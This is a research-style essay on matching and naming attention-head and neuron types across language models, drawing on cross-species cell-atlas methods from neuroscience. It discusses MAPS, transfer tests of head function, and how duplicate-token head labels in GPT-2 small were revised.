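Matching types is easiest between runs that differ only in their seed, because they have the same number of layers and heads, the same vocabulary and the same training data. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-70B differ in all of these. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, five times as many heads in total, and its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens. If a type appears in only one of the two models, any of these differences could be the reason.

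Many measurements also stop working across models. Whole attention patterns don't align across tokenizers, the Projection Kernel worked only within each model, in BLOOM and Qwen2, and the StarCoder2 autoencoders did worse on models of a very different size.

### How biologists match cell types across species

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues, 2021) found that in the region that controls fine movement, inhibitory cells made up 33% of nerve cells in humans, 23% in marmosets (small monkeys) and 16% in mice. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (Callaway, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which combined this work with related studies, reports that clustering each species separately gave 127 human, 94 marmoset and 116 mouse cell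 types.

To find the types that all three species share, Bakken and colleagues did the following:

1. Keep only the 14,870 genes that have exactly one counterpart in each species.
2. Sample similar numbers of cells from each species. One group of excitatory cells had eight clusters in humans and three in mice, so they took up to 200 cells from each human cluster and 533 from each mouse cluster.
3. Integrate the data. Software adjusts the three datasets until cells with similar patterns of gene activity lie close together.
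4. Over-cluster the result into many small groups, and arrange these in a tree.
5. Score each branch for how well it mixes the species, and for how stable it is when the tree is rebuilt from random 95% samples of the cells.
6. Find the finest branches that still mix the species well, and merge everything below them.
7. Compare the merged groups with each species' own clusters, and merge further where they conflict.

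The mixing score uses entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of a branch's cells that come from species $i$, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of species in the branch. It is 3 for an equal mix and 1 if all the cells come from one species. Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.5. Bakken and colleagues required 2.9 for inhibitory cells and 2.75 for excitatory ones. They call these numbers entropies, but they must be on the $e^H$ scale, because $H$ itself can't exceed 1.1 for three species.

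They ended with 24 inhibitory, 13 excitatory and 8 non-neuronal types. These 45 types are much coarser than the taxonomy of any one species. Some match one cluster in each species, while others match several clusters in one species to several in another. Callaway and colleagues suggest that these several-to-several matches could come from clustering too finely or too coarsely, from the difficulty of aligning very similar cells, or from a real increase in diversity in one species. Cells from humans and marmosets, which are more closely related, could be matched more finely with each other than with mouse cells.

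The balanced sampling in step 2 would be essential for attention heads. Without it, Llama-3.1-70B would contribute five heads for every one from Pythia-6.9B, and the larger model would determine most of the clusters.

### When integration invents a match

Integration moves datasets towards one another, so it can pair unrelated groups. If one model has successor heads and another has none, the software might place the successor heads on top of the closest heads in the second model, and the branch would then look well mixed. The pruning step adds to this bias because it merges a group found in only one species into a larger group that all of them share.

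*Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, which compares cell types across studies without first aligning the datasets. Each study labels its own cells. The method then hides one study's labels and scores each of its cells for every type. The score is the share of the cell's total similarity that comes from labelled cells of that type. If the types are real, these scores should recover the hidden labels. The AUROC measures how well they do. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the type scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance.

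Suppose model B has two induction heads and four duplicate-token heads, and each is scored for its similarity to model A's induction heads. The induction heads score 0.9 and 0.6, and the duplicate-token heads score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If each induction head is paired with each duplicate-token head, the induction head scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. With so few heads, a perfect AUROC would happen by chance one time in 15, so researchers should pool several runs of each model.

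Crow and colleagues applied the method to 45 subtypes of inhibitory cell from three studies and found matches for 24 of them, which formed 11 groups. They also showed how much the score depends on which cells are compared. Even randomly chosen sets of genes separated nerve cells from other brain cells with an average AUROC of 0.80. Induction heads could be similarly easy to tell from all other heads, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the type has a sharp boundary.

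A stricter version, called one-vs-best, compares a type only with its closest competitor. On this test, the most distinctive inhibitory types in Bakken and colleagues' atlas averaged 0.99 within a species and 0.88 across species. Closely related subtypes averaged 0.84 within a species but 0.50 across species, which is no better than guessing. Some of the 24 inhibitory types therefore seem to depend on the integration. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* keeps a match only if each type is the other's best match and the one-vs-best score is above 0.7 in both directions.

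Every type has a best match in another network, even if it has no true counterpart there. In *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026) asked why primate atlases list a group of inhibitory cells called Pax6 and mouse atlases don't. They found a mouse match for all nine primate groups they tested, including Pax6, whose counterparts were mostly cells that mouse atlases call Sncg. The primate Sncg group also had a best match, but other groups scored almost as well, and the matching mouse cells showed little expression of its marker genes. The primate Sncg group appeared again in two more primate datasets, while the closest cells in rats and tree shrews belonged to an offshoot of another group. Werner and colleagues suggest that the primate Sncg group evolved in primates.

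The confusion came partly from naming groups after single genes. The gene *SNCG* is a strong marker for one group of cells in mice, but in primates it is more active in a different branch of inhibitory cells. Sets of ten or more markers gave much more consistent matches. Researchers could make the same mistake if they call a component an "induction head" based on one score.

A match score is easier to interpret with a floor and a ceiling. In *Selective collateralization of transcriptomically distinct neurons organizes visual-stream output*, Majeed, Rue and colleagues (2026) mapped where nerve cells in the mouse visual cortex send their fibres, and compared these cells with others traced earlier by an older method. Their cells' best matches averaged 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The traced cells matched one another at 0.80, which serves as the ceiling, and cells the team deliberately shifted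 by 1.5 mm scored 0.38, which serves as the floor. A score of 0.77 is therefore about as high as could be expected. For heads from different models, matches between two seeds of the same model could serve as a sensible ceiling, and matches for scrambled data as a floor.

Two further checks take little effort. In *Cross-species transcriptomic atlas of dorsal root ganglia reveals species-specific programs*, a tree built from MetaNeighbor scores for four species grouped the cells mainly by type, not by species. If a similar tree grouped attention heads by model, the measurements would reflect differences between models more than differences between types. Researchers can also hold out a whole model family. *Concentrating cell-type-specific transcriptional signatures in bone marrow from interspecies comparisons* reports that 364 genes, chosen by comparing three primates, also separated the cell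 types of the mouse motor cortex. Similarly, researchers could choose measurements and cutoffs on GPT-2 and Pythia, then test them once on Llama.

### Comparing heads through the vocabulary

Cross-species studies rely on shared genes, and language models have a rough equivalent in shared words. Their residual streams differ, but each model turns its stream into scores for tokens, and many of those tokens are the same words. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use this in a method called MAPS. If $e_s$ is the vector that represents token $s$ at the input and $u_t$ is the vector that produces the logit of token $t$ at the output, then

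$$M_{st}=u_t^\top W_{OV}\,e_s$$

measures how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. It needs no text, because everything in the formula comes from the model's weights.

To test for a relation $R$, such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list $D_R$ of token pairs, such as France and Paris. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most:

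$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf 1\big[t\in \mathrm{top}_k(M_{s\cdot})\big].$$

If the list has 100 countries and the right capital is in the top $k$ for 40 of them, the score is 0.40. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 0.15. For most relations, they set $k$ to 10 for models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and to 25 for Llama-3.1, or about 0.02% of the vocabulary in both cases. They can also reverse the signs in $M$ to look for heads that suppress the second token.

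The study tested 20 relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models. The relations included copying a name, finding a word's first letter, forming a comparative and translating English into French. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores usually correlated well with what the heads wrote when the model read a short prompt (0.71 to 0.95 for most relations). Switching off the country-to-capital heads in Pythia-12B cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while switching off random heads left it at 95%.

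The highest score for a given relation was similar across models, despite their different architectures and training data. This is evidence that the operations recur, but not that they define separate types of head. Scores for a relation were spread over many heads instead of being high for a few and near zero for the rest, so the number of "country-to-capital heads" depends heavily on the 0.15 cutoff.

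Elhelo and Geva also sorted the relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation) and counted the heads that implement relations from more than one. Among heads with at least one relation, the share was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models, and 11% in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The share differs only between model families, so what Elhelo and Geva describe as a general decrease with model size could reflect architecture, vocabulary or training data. They suggest that grouped-query attention may explain the low figure for Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that heads in the same group often implement the same relations, so researchers shouldn't count such heads as independent examples of a type.

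The comparison isn't perfectly even. Elhelo and Geva kept only pairs in which each word is a single token for the given model, so the list differed slightly between tokenizers. A comparison of exact scores should use only the pairs that meet this condition in every model.

A more serious limit is that MAPS examines only the OV matrix. It found the known name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 25 more heads that perform similar operations. Those heads could copy names well without attending to names at the right moment, as a name mover must. An induction head could also score highly for copying, because MAPS doesn't measure how a head chooses the token it copies. MAPS also covers early layers poorly, perhaps because heads there write information that doesn't correspond to output words. Its scores are useful columns for comparing models, but researchers need to add measurements of attention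 before they cluster the heads.

MAPS can find only the relations on its list, so Elhelo and Geva also tried working without one. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia-6.9B, they selected the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix enlarges most, relative to their original length, and listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each. They then used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each head's results. It described one for 62% of the heads, including heads that map a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month. In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. Its descriptions could suggest new relations to test in other models.

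### Comparing neurons through their own weights

The cosines that Gerstner and Schütze use to classify neurons need no shared vocabulary. In a gated model, a neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream, where Swish is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The gate vector therefore mostly controls whether the neuron acts, and the input vector controls how much it writes and with which sign. Comparing each of them with the output vector gives six classes:

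| | Gate and output lie along the same line | Gate and output are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output point the same way | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Input and output point opposite ways | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Input and output are unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might, for example, strengthen a prediction of "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. This class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, which come from six families and range from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

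Other features are less general. OLMo models have a separate cluster of conditional depletion neurons in their middle layers, which many of the other models lack, and the first layer differs considerably from model to model. GPT-2, an older model, differs even more. Its neurons have no gate, so only three of the six classes apply to them: enrichment, depletion and orthogonal output. Its neurons that remove what they detect are mostly in early layers, while in gated models they are mostly in late ones. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. The gate may well be the cause, but GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its size and training data. A fairer test would train two otherwise similar models on the same data, one with gates and one without.

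Although the overall pattern recurs, the six classes are probably not separate types. If orthogonal output neurons were a distinct type, many neurons should have both cosines close to zero. Gerstner and Schütze found no such cluster, and many of the neurons they put in this class belong to larger clouds that lean towards enrichment or depletion. Plotting the cosines at each relative depth therefore seems a better way to compare models than counting the neurons in each class.

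### Induction in protein models

Language models and protein models are very different transformers because they have no words in common. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and a protein language model treats each amino acid in the chain as a token. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied two such models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Both learn to fill in hidden amino acids and, unlike GPT-2, can use context from both sides.

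MAPS cannot compare these models with GPT-2, but a test using repeated random tokens works with any vocabulary. Pomerants and colleagues generated sequences of 200 random amino acids that contained the same segment twice, and hid one amino acid in one of the copies. ESM-3 filled it in correctly 99.8% of the time. On natural proteins with two copies of a segment that differed because of mutations, it was right 79% of the time.

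They then found that 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 matter for the mutated repeats. K-means sorted these into 99 heads that attend a fixed distance away, 43 that favour certain amino acids, and a small group of induction heads. From the hidden position, an induction head attends to the matching position in the other copy and raises the probability of the amino acid there. This is close to what induction heads do in GPT-2, and their relations to other components look similar too. The hidden position's neighbours have little direct effect on the induction heads, which seem to rely on earlier components, including the fixed-distance heads.

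This is good evidence that induction does not depend on human language. It is weaker evidence for three distinct types of head, because the clustering inputs included scores for induction, fixed distance and amino-acid preference, and the clusters were likely to follow those scores. Pomerants and colleagues also clustered only heads that matter for one task, so heads that fall between the groups could be missing.

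The researchers regard the heads that favour certain amino acids as specific to protein models. Language models may have a loose counterpart, since some heads in BERT attend mostly to punctuation and marker tokens. The difference between the two protein models is clearer. The researchers found neurons in ESM-3 that respond to glycine and proline, two amino acids that disrupt a common spiral shape in proteins, but found none in ESM-C. This may be because ESM-3 also learned from protein structures and functions, while ESM-C learned only from sequences. But the researchers examined only the neurons that matter for repeats, so ESM-C could have such neurons elsewhere.

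### Shared, family-specific and splitting types

A type from one model can have a counterpart in every model, have counterparts only in related models, or correspond to part of a broader type in smaller ones. Label transfer gives different results in each case:

| Outcome | Result of label transfer | Example from cells | Candidate in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | High scores in every family, even against the closest competitor | Chandelier cells | Induction heads |
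| Confined to a family | High scores within the family, near chance outside it | Primate Sncg cells | OLMo's conditional depletion neurons |
| Splits as models grow | The broad type transfers to small models, but its subtypes don't | Some Vip cells | Exact and loose induction |

Induction heads have the strongest evidence of being a shared type, because they appear in two-layer language models, large language models and protein models. Successor heads have been found less widely, but they recur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. Researchers have not shown that either type transfers between families as a whole, with the same boundary, on a one-vs-best test.

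Showing that a type is confined to one family is harder, because a search can miss a type that is present. Bakken and colleagues had only 40 human cells of one rare type found in the brain's outer lining, compared with 2,329 from mice. Marmoset cells of this type looked more like mouse cells than human ones in overall gene activity, probably because the human sample was too small. Researchers can measure every head in a network, but a head may still seem to be missing if the text never triggers it. They should first check that the text triggers the type in models known to have it.

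To test for splitting, researchers need models of several sizes that share an architecture and training data, with several seeds at each size. Suppose they label exact and loose induction heads in the large models, and the labels transfer between large runs with a one-vs-best score of 0.90. In the small models, the combined induction type still separates from duplicate-token heads at 0.95, but exact and loose induction separate at only 0.52. That would suggest the small models have induction heads without the two subtypes. The measurements could also be noisier in small models, so researchers should check whether any other pair of subtypes transfers between small runs.

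Bakken and colleagues found this pattern in one group of Vip cells. Within that group, they could match several subtypes between humans and marmosets but not between humans and mice. They kept the broad type in the taxonomy for all three species. A taxonomy of attention heads could likewise list induction as a shared type and record the model sizes and families in which each subtype appears.

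## Testing and recording what a type does

Even if the same cluster of heads appears in every model, its name can still be wrong. Clustering shows only that the heads are similar on the chosen measurements. Calling them name movers implies that they move names into the answer and that the model's answer depends on their doing so. Researchers need to test that claim with evidence that wasn't used to form the cluster, and record the result so that others know what the name means.

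### How well different kinds of evidence agree in cells

Biologists can test a cell type with Patch-seq, which takes several measurements from the same nerve cell. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to the cell, records its electrical response to pulses of current, fills it with a dye that reveals its shape, and draws out some of its contents to sequence the RNA. Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues used Patch-seq on inhibitory cells from the mouse visual cortex in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells* (2020). They got usable RNA and electrical data from 4,270 cells and traced the shapes of 517.

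Earlier studies of the same region had found 60 inhibitory types by gene activity but only 26 by shape and electrical behaviour. Gouwens and colleagues assigned each new cell to one of the 60 gene types, which came from a separate set of cells. They then trained random forests to predict the assignments from the other measurements:

| Predicted from | Groups to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical behaviour | Broad subclasses | Over 90% |
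| Electrical behaviour | Fine gene types | About 61% |
| Shape | Fine gene types | About 40% |
| Both | Fine gene types | 62% |
| Both | Merged types | About 78% |

An accuracy of 61% is far better than guessing among dozens of types, but classifying cells by their electrical behaviour still gets about four in ten wrong. Even so, for most pairs of types, two separate distributions fit the electrical data significantly better than one. Types can therefore differ clearly on average even when many of their members are hard to tell apart.

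Most gene types were spread over several of the groups based on shape and electrical behaviour, and most of those groups contained several gene types. Gouwens and colleagues therefore merged combinations of gene type and group that were easily confused, which left 28 types. The 78% accuracy for these types isn't directly comparable with the 62% for gene types because, as they point out, the classifier had fewer types to choose from. The merged types were also partly based on the same shape and electrical data that the classifier used to predict them.

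*Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* describes a similar study of 1,329 cells, 646 of them with traced shapes, which also took its types from separate data. Yuste and colleagues noted in 2020 that different kinds of evidence agree well on the major subclasses, but that most of the finer branches still needed validation. In the mouse visual cortex, for example, the major branches of excitatory cells send their fibres to different places, but the destinations of the finer types overlap. This is possibly because long-range connections form early in development and leave little trace in adult gene activity, so a mismatch between gene activity and connections does not necessarily mean that a type is wrong. Among attention heads, a broad type such as induction may likewise pass functional tests more easily than its subtypes.

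### Four tests for the role of a head

Researchers can test the function of a head more directly than biologists can test that of a cell, because they can change what it does and rerun the model. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four tests that people often treat as one:

1. **Necessity:** does removing the head damage the behaviour?
2. **Decodability:** can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's output?
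3. **Repair:** if the head's normal output is restored in the same prompt, does the damage go away?
4. **Transfer:** if the head's output moves to a prompt that asks for a different computation, does the model switch to the first computation?

Quirke ran these tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The five task families were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times, with 25 prompts each. About eight of the 15 combinations of model and task family received the full transfer test with controls.

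To measure necessity, Quirke set a head's output to zero and recorded how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. If $\Delta_f$ is the fall for family $f$, the head's selectivity for a target family is

$$s=\Delta_{\text{target}}-\max_{f\neq\text{target}}\Delta_f .$$

The subtraction matters because removing heads can harm other families of questions as much as the one they were picked for. In Mistral, removing five heads that Quirke had picked for arithmetic lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.951 on arithmetic and by 0.953 on another family, so the arithmetic drop alone is not good evidence for "arithmetic heads". Including a control family of factual questions, 13 of 18 combinations gave a clearly selective set of five heads.

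Selectivity also depends on the prompts and on how damage is measured. The leading arithmetic head in Qwen, head 12 of layer 23, passed the first screen. But when it was removed in a larger check, the model lost 11 of 120 correct arithmetic answers (9.2%) and up to 10% on other tasks. Quirke concludes that the head supports the answer in general, so "arithmetic head" would be the wrong name.

### Passing three tests and failing the fourth

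The clearest case is clock arithmetic in Qwen. Removing the five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), which cut the probability to about 15% of its normal value. The largest loss on any other family was 0.486 nats. Quirke then tested the leading head, head 0 of layer 0. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, but restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore has most of its effect while the model processes the prompt.

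To test transfer, Quirke took the head's output from a time-addition prompt and put it into a matching time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control that used two prompts for the same computation in different forms, the rise was 1.338. Answers in impossible formats also became more likely, so the head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the choice between adding and subtracting.

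The other heads that worked mainly on the prompt also failed:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Head 0 of layer 0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Head 5 of layer 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Head 11 of layer 8 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Head 4 of layer 6 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
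| Mistral, dates | Head 12 of layer 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | Head 1 of layer 8 | 0.95 | Moved, but so did the controls |

Some of these failures have plausible explanations. Heads in the first layer can read only the tokens themselves, so they are unlikely to encode an abstract choice of operation. The Mistral comparison head counts as decodable because a classifier could tell from the selected heads which family a prompt belonged to, but from that head alone it identified the particular comparison, such as largest or smallest, only 4% of the time. A head that doesn't encode the operation can't transfer it, and a head that writes much the same output whichever operation the prompt requests should produce a change near zero.

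### Can the transfer test detect anything?

If the transfer test never gives a positive result, its failures are weak evidence. Quirke therefore tried similar interventions in cases where the state was known to exist. In Qwen, Quirke calculated a function vector from examples of a task and added it to prompts that left the task unclear, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero. The prompts in the transfer tests also named a competing task, so this control covers only the easier case, where the prompt leaves the task unclear.

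Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times, from different seeds, to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. All three runs learned the task perfectly. In one run, a compact state at a single position stored the choice of operation. Adding the right direction there made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random direction. The other two runs had no comparably strong state to test. This matters for a taxonomy because runs that behave identically may not share an internal part that researchers can locate and alter.

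The positive controls changed the residual stream, while the failed tests changed attention head outputs. No control shows that the method would detect an operation carried out by a head in a large model. Quirke therefore describes the result as a separation between kinds of evidence and does not claim that such heads don't exist.

A further experiment in Qwen used nested arithmetic such as $(a\pm b)\times c$. Quirke found a direction in the residual stream that clearly distinguished an inner plus from an inner minus, and added it while the model was answering. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to change plus to minus or in 32 attempts to change minus to plus. The true success rate for each change could still be as high as 11%, and one of the two interventions barely affected the model.

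The study also used only fixed prompt templates and models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Quirke did not test whether MLP layers or larger groups of heads carry the operation, and the transfer results for heads lack full uncertainty estimates. Quirke warns against turning descriptions such as "prompt-side" and "answer-side" into general classes of head before they are replicated more widely.

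### Testing a whole type in new models

Quirke chose heads because removing them did damage, so it was no surprise that they were necessary. A test of a type can avoid this circularity by finding its members through their markers, in models that nobody used to define the type. It could go like this:

1. Fix the markers and cutoffs. Write down which behaviour should suffer if the heads are removed, and which behaviours should not.
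2. Apply the markers to new models to find the type's members.
3. Remove all the members in a model and calculate their selectivity.
4. Remove the same number of other heads from the same layers, and repeat this with many different sets.
5. Move the members' outputs between prompts, and compare the effect with matched controls.
6. Report every model, including those in which the type was missing or failed.

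As with universal neurons, a fair comparison uses heads from the same layers, ideally with outputs of similar size.

Suppose a new run of GPT-2 small has two name movers in layer 9 and one in layer 10. There are 45 ways to choose two of the other ten heads in layer 9 and 11 ways to choose one of the other heads in layer 10, which gives 495 comparison sets. If the name movers are no different from other heads, the chance that removing them does more damage than removing any comparison set is 1 in 496, or 0.2%.

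A type with one member per run is harder to test. In a layer of 12 heads, that member can be compared with only 11 others, so it has a 1 in 12 (8.3%) probability of ranking first by chance. The probability that this happens in two independent runs is 1 in 144 (0.7%). Rare types therefore need several new runs even when their effects are large.

A small effect from disabling heads doesn't always mean that their name is wrong, because other heads may take over, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. One remedy is to measure the heads' direct contribution to the logits, before later heads can compensate. Another is to disable the backup heads as well and compare the result with disabling the backups alone.

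The transfer test has to match what the type's name implies. A name mover should carry a particular name, so moving the outputs of name movers from a prompt whose answer is "Alice" into a prompt whose answer is "Mary" should make "Alice" more likely. The control uses a source prompt that mentions Alice but has a different answer. If the probability of "Alice" rises just as much, the heads are carrying any name in the prompt instead of the correct one. An induction head's output contains the token it has copied, not a general instruction to repeat text, so its failure to start a repetition in another prompt is not evidence against calling it an induction head.

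### The duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small

Researchers can find some naming mistakes without an intervention. One concerns the three heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues named duplicate-token heads. In 2026, Yamagiwa and colleagues needed labelled heads for their study of wiring, so they recalculated the scores using 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens repeated once. They measured how much each head attends from a token to its earlier copy, and how much it attends from each token to itself, which is called the identity score.

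| Head | Duplicate-token score | Identity score | Original label | Label after the recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 5 of layer 0 | 0.703 | 0.639 | None | Duplicate-token |
| Head 0 of layer 3 | 0.660 | 0.163 | Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token |
| Head 1 of layer 0 | 0.133 | 0.918 | Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token |
| Head 10 of layer 0 | Not in the top ten | 0.235 | Duplicate-token | None |

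Head 10 of layer 0 scored no higher than 0.023, the score of the tenth-ranked head, so Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with head 5. They point out that Wang and colleagues' own plot already showed a high score for head 5 and a low one for head 10. Yet *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, also from 2026, gives the original list. Anyone who uses that list to grade an automated interpretability tool could mark a correct answer as wrong.

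The recount also leaves in place a doubtful label for head 1 of layer 0. Together, the two scores imply that at the second copy of a token, this head gives about 85% of its attention to that token itself and 13% to the earlier copy. For head 5, the figures are about 29% and 70%. Both heads attend to tokens identical to the current one, but only head 5 attends mainly to the earlier copy. Judged by attention alone, head 1 is better described as an identity head. Heads 1 and 10 might still help detect repeated names in Wang and colleagues' sentences, because scores on random tokens don't measure what a head contributes to that task.

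The labels for induction heads changed too. Only two of Wang and colleagues' four induction heads are among the ten highest scorers in the recount. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave the label to any head in the top ten that didn't already have a different label. Head 0 of layer 5 became an induction head with a score of 0.425, while head 9 of layer 9 scored higher, at 0.458, but remained a name mover. This rule was a reasonable way to give each head one label for their purposes, but the two heads' labels differ partly because of the order in which researchers assigned them.

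### Keeping the identifier separate from the name

Biologists have had similar trouble with names. *The Neuron Phenotype Ontology* describes a mouse line, used to label a group of inhibitory cells, that appears as "SST" in one classification and "Sst-IRES-FlpO" in another. Readers can't tell from the names that these are the same line, so the ontology links both to a shared identifier. More recently, *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes a taxonomy that uses the same terms and marker definitions for humans, two kinds of monkey and mice.

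The most useful precedent for naming attention heads is the scheme in *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020). It borrows from genetics, where databases track the same gene through successive versions of a genome. Each taxonomy gets an identifier based on its date, and each group of cells gets a number within it. For example, CS202002013_28 is group 28 in a taxonomy dated 1 February 2020. The identifier doesn't describe the cells, so it doesn't have to change when biologists learn more about them.

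A group's record has separate fields for different kinds of name. A group can have one preferred name, usually the one in the original publication, and one aligned name from a shared vocabulary, which links it to matching groups elsewhere. It can also have any number of other names. The record includes a citation for each name and identifies the person who assigned it. For example, one rare type of inhibitory neuron is called "Inh L1-6 SST NPY" in human data and "Sst Chodl" in mouse data, and its aligned name in both is "Sst Chodl".

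Miller and colleagues leave the aligned name blank when the match is poor. One human dataset, based on chemical marks on DNA, had a cluster that covered Sst Chodl cells and several other types, so they gave it no aligned name and only listed the clusters it overlaps. Most excitatory cells in turtles had no clear equivalent in mammals, so the researchers gave them only the broadest names.

Yao and colleagues show why the identifier shouldn't depend on the name. They named their mouse brain types using the region, the main neurotransmitter, sometimes a marker gene or two, and numbers that follow the order of the tree. Those names are informative, but a new branch in the tree could change many of them, so the team added separate accession numbers, following the Allen Institute's proposal.

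### An example record

A record for duplicate-token heads might look like this. The scores come from the recount, but the identifier, the cutoff and the third version are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AH202612051_14 |
| Aligned name | Duplicate-token head |
| Marker | Average attention of at least 0.5 from a repeated token to its earlier copy |
| Text | 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once |
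| Model | GPT-2 small, final checkpoint |
| Members | Head 5 of layer 0 (0.703); head 0 of layer 3 (0.660) |
| Near misses | Head 1 of layer 0 (0.133) |
| Evidence for where it attends | Measured in one model |
| Evidence for what it does | One task in one model, for a partly different set of heads |
| Test in new models | Not run |
| Version 1 | Heads 1 and 10 of layer 0; head 0 of layer 3 |
| Version 2 | Head 5 of layer 0 replaces head 10 |
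| Version 3 | New cutoff of 0.5 removes head 1 of layer 0 |

A fixed cutoff would have prevented most of the confusion. Neither the original list nor the recount had one, so readers couldn't tell why a score of 0.133 was high enough. Recording the text and checkpoint as well lets anyone repeat the measurement. Listing the near misses shows how much the membership depends on the cutoff, and lets later researchers restore a head without starting again.

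The two evidence fields need to stay separate because a head can be added to a type because of its attention before anyone has tested its effect on the answer. For example, the original study of the Mary-and-John task did not examine head 5 of layer 0 as a duplicate-token head. Its attention doesn't show that it has the same effect as the other heads of that type, so its functional evidence should stay blank until someone tests it. A single grade such as "well supported" would hide the missing functional evidence.

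Each test also needs at least four possible results: passed, failed, not run and invalid. Quirke's attempt to repeat the nested-sum experiment in Llama broke down before the intervention, so it is not evidence for or against the idea. If a record listed it as failed, later readers would think there were negative results from two models when there were negative results from only one.

Miller and colleagues' scheme gives each new version of a taxonomy new identifiers, and curators can link old and new groups through the cells they share. Linking should be easier for neural networks, because anyone can download the same checkpoint of GPT-2 small and measure the same 144 heads. Each version can list which heads changed type and whether an old type continued, split, merged or disappeared. A researcher who reads "duplicate-token head" in an older paper can then look up which heads the term covered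 at the time.

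## Components that fit no type

Even a careful taxonomy will leave some heads without a type. There are at least six reasons why a head might not fit, and each calls for a different response:

| Why the head has no type | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly measured | Its scores change type from one sample of text to another | Use more text |
| Inactive | Its output is tiny for its layer on nearly every text | Flag it and try other kinds of text |
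| Between two types | It stays close to the same boundary however much text is used | Record both types, or the broader type that contains them |
| Doing several jobs | Its strongest attention links fall into separate clumps | Label each behaviour |
| Unique to one run | No head in any other run resembles it | List it, but don't make it a type |
| Member of an undescribed type | Similar unassigned heads turn up in several runs | Propose a type and test it in new runs |

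It makes sense to start with the first two tests, because a poorly measured or inactive head can look like any of the other kinds.

### Core and intermediate cells

Atlas builders have a standard way to find cells that lie between types. *Adult Mouse Cortical Cell Taxonomy Revealed by Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (Tasic, 2016) describes an atlas of 1,679 cells from the mouse visual cortex, sorted into 49 types. After clustering, a random forest repeatedly reclassified every cell. Tasic distinguishes 1,424 core cells, which were consistently put in the same cluster, from 255 intermediate cells, which landed in more than one.

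Some earlier studies had discarded intermediate cells, and others had given each one a single identity. Tasic's team kept them because they might reflect real continua, and drew them in a "constellation diagram", where each type is a disc and a thicker line between two discs means more intermediate cells. Only one intermediate cell linked the major classes (excitatory, inhibitory and non-neuronal), but many linked three types from layer 4 of the cortex.

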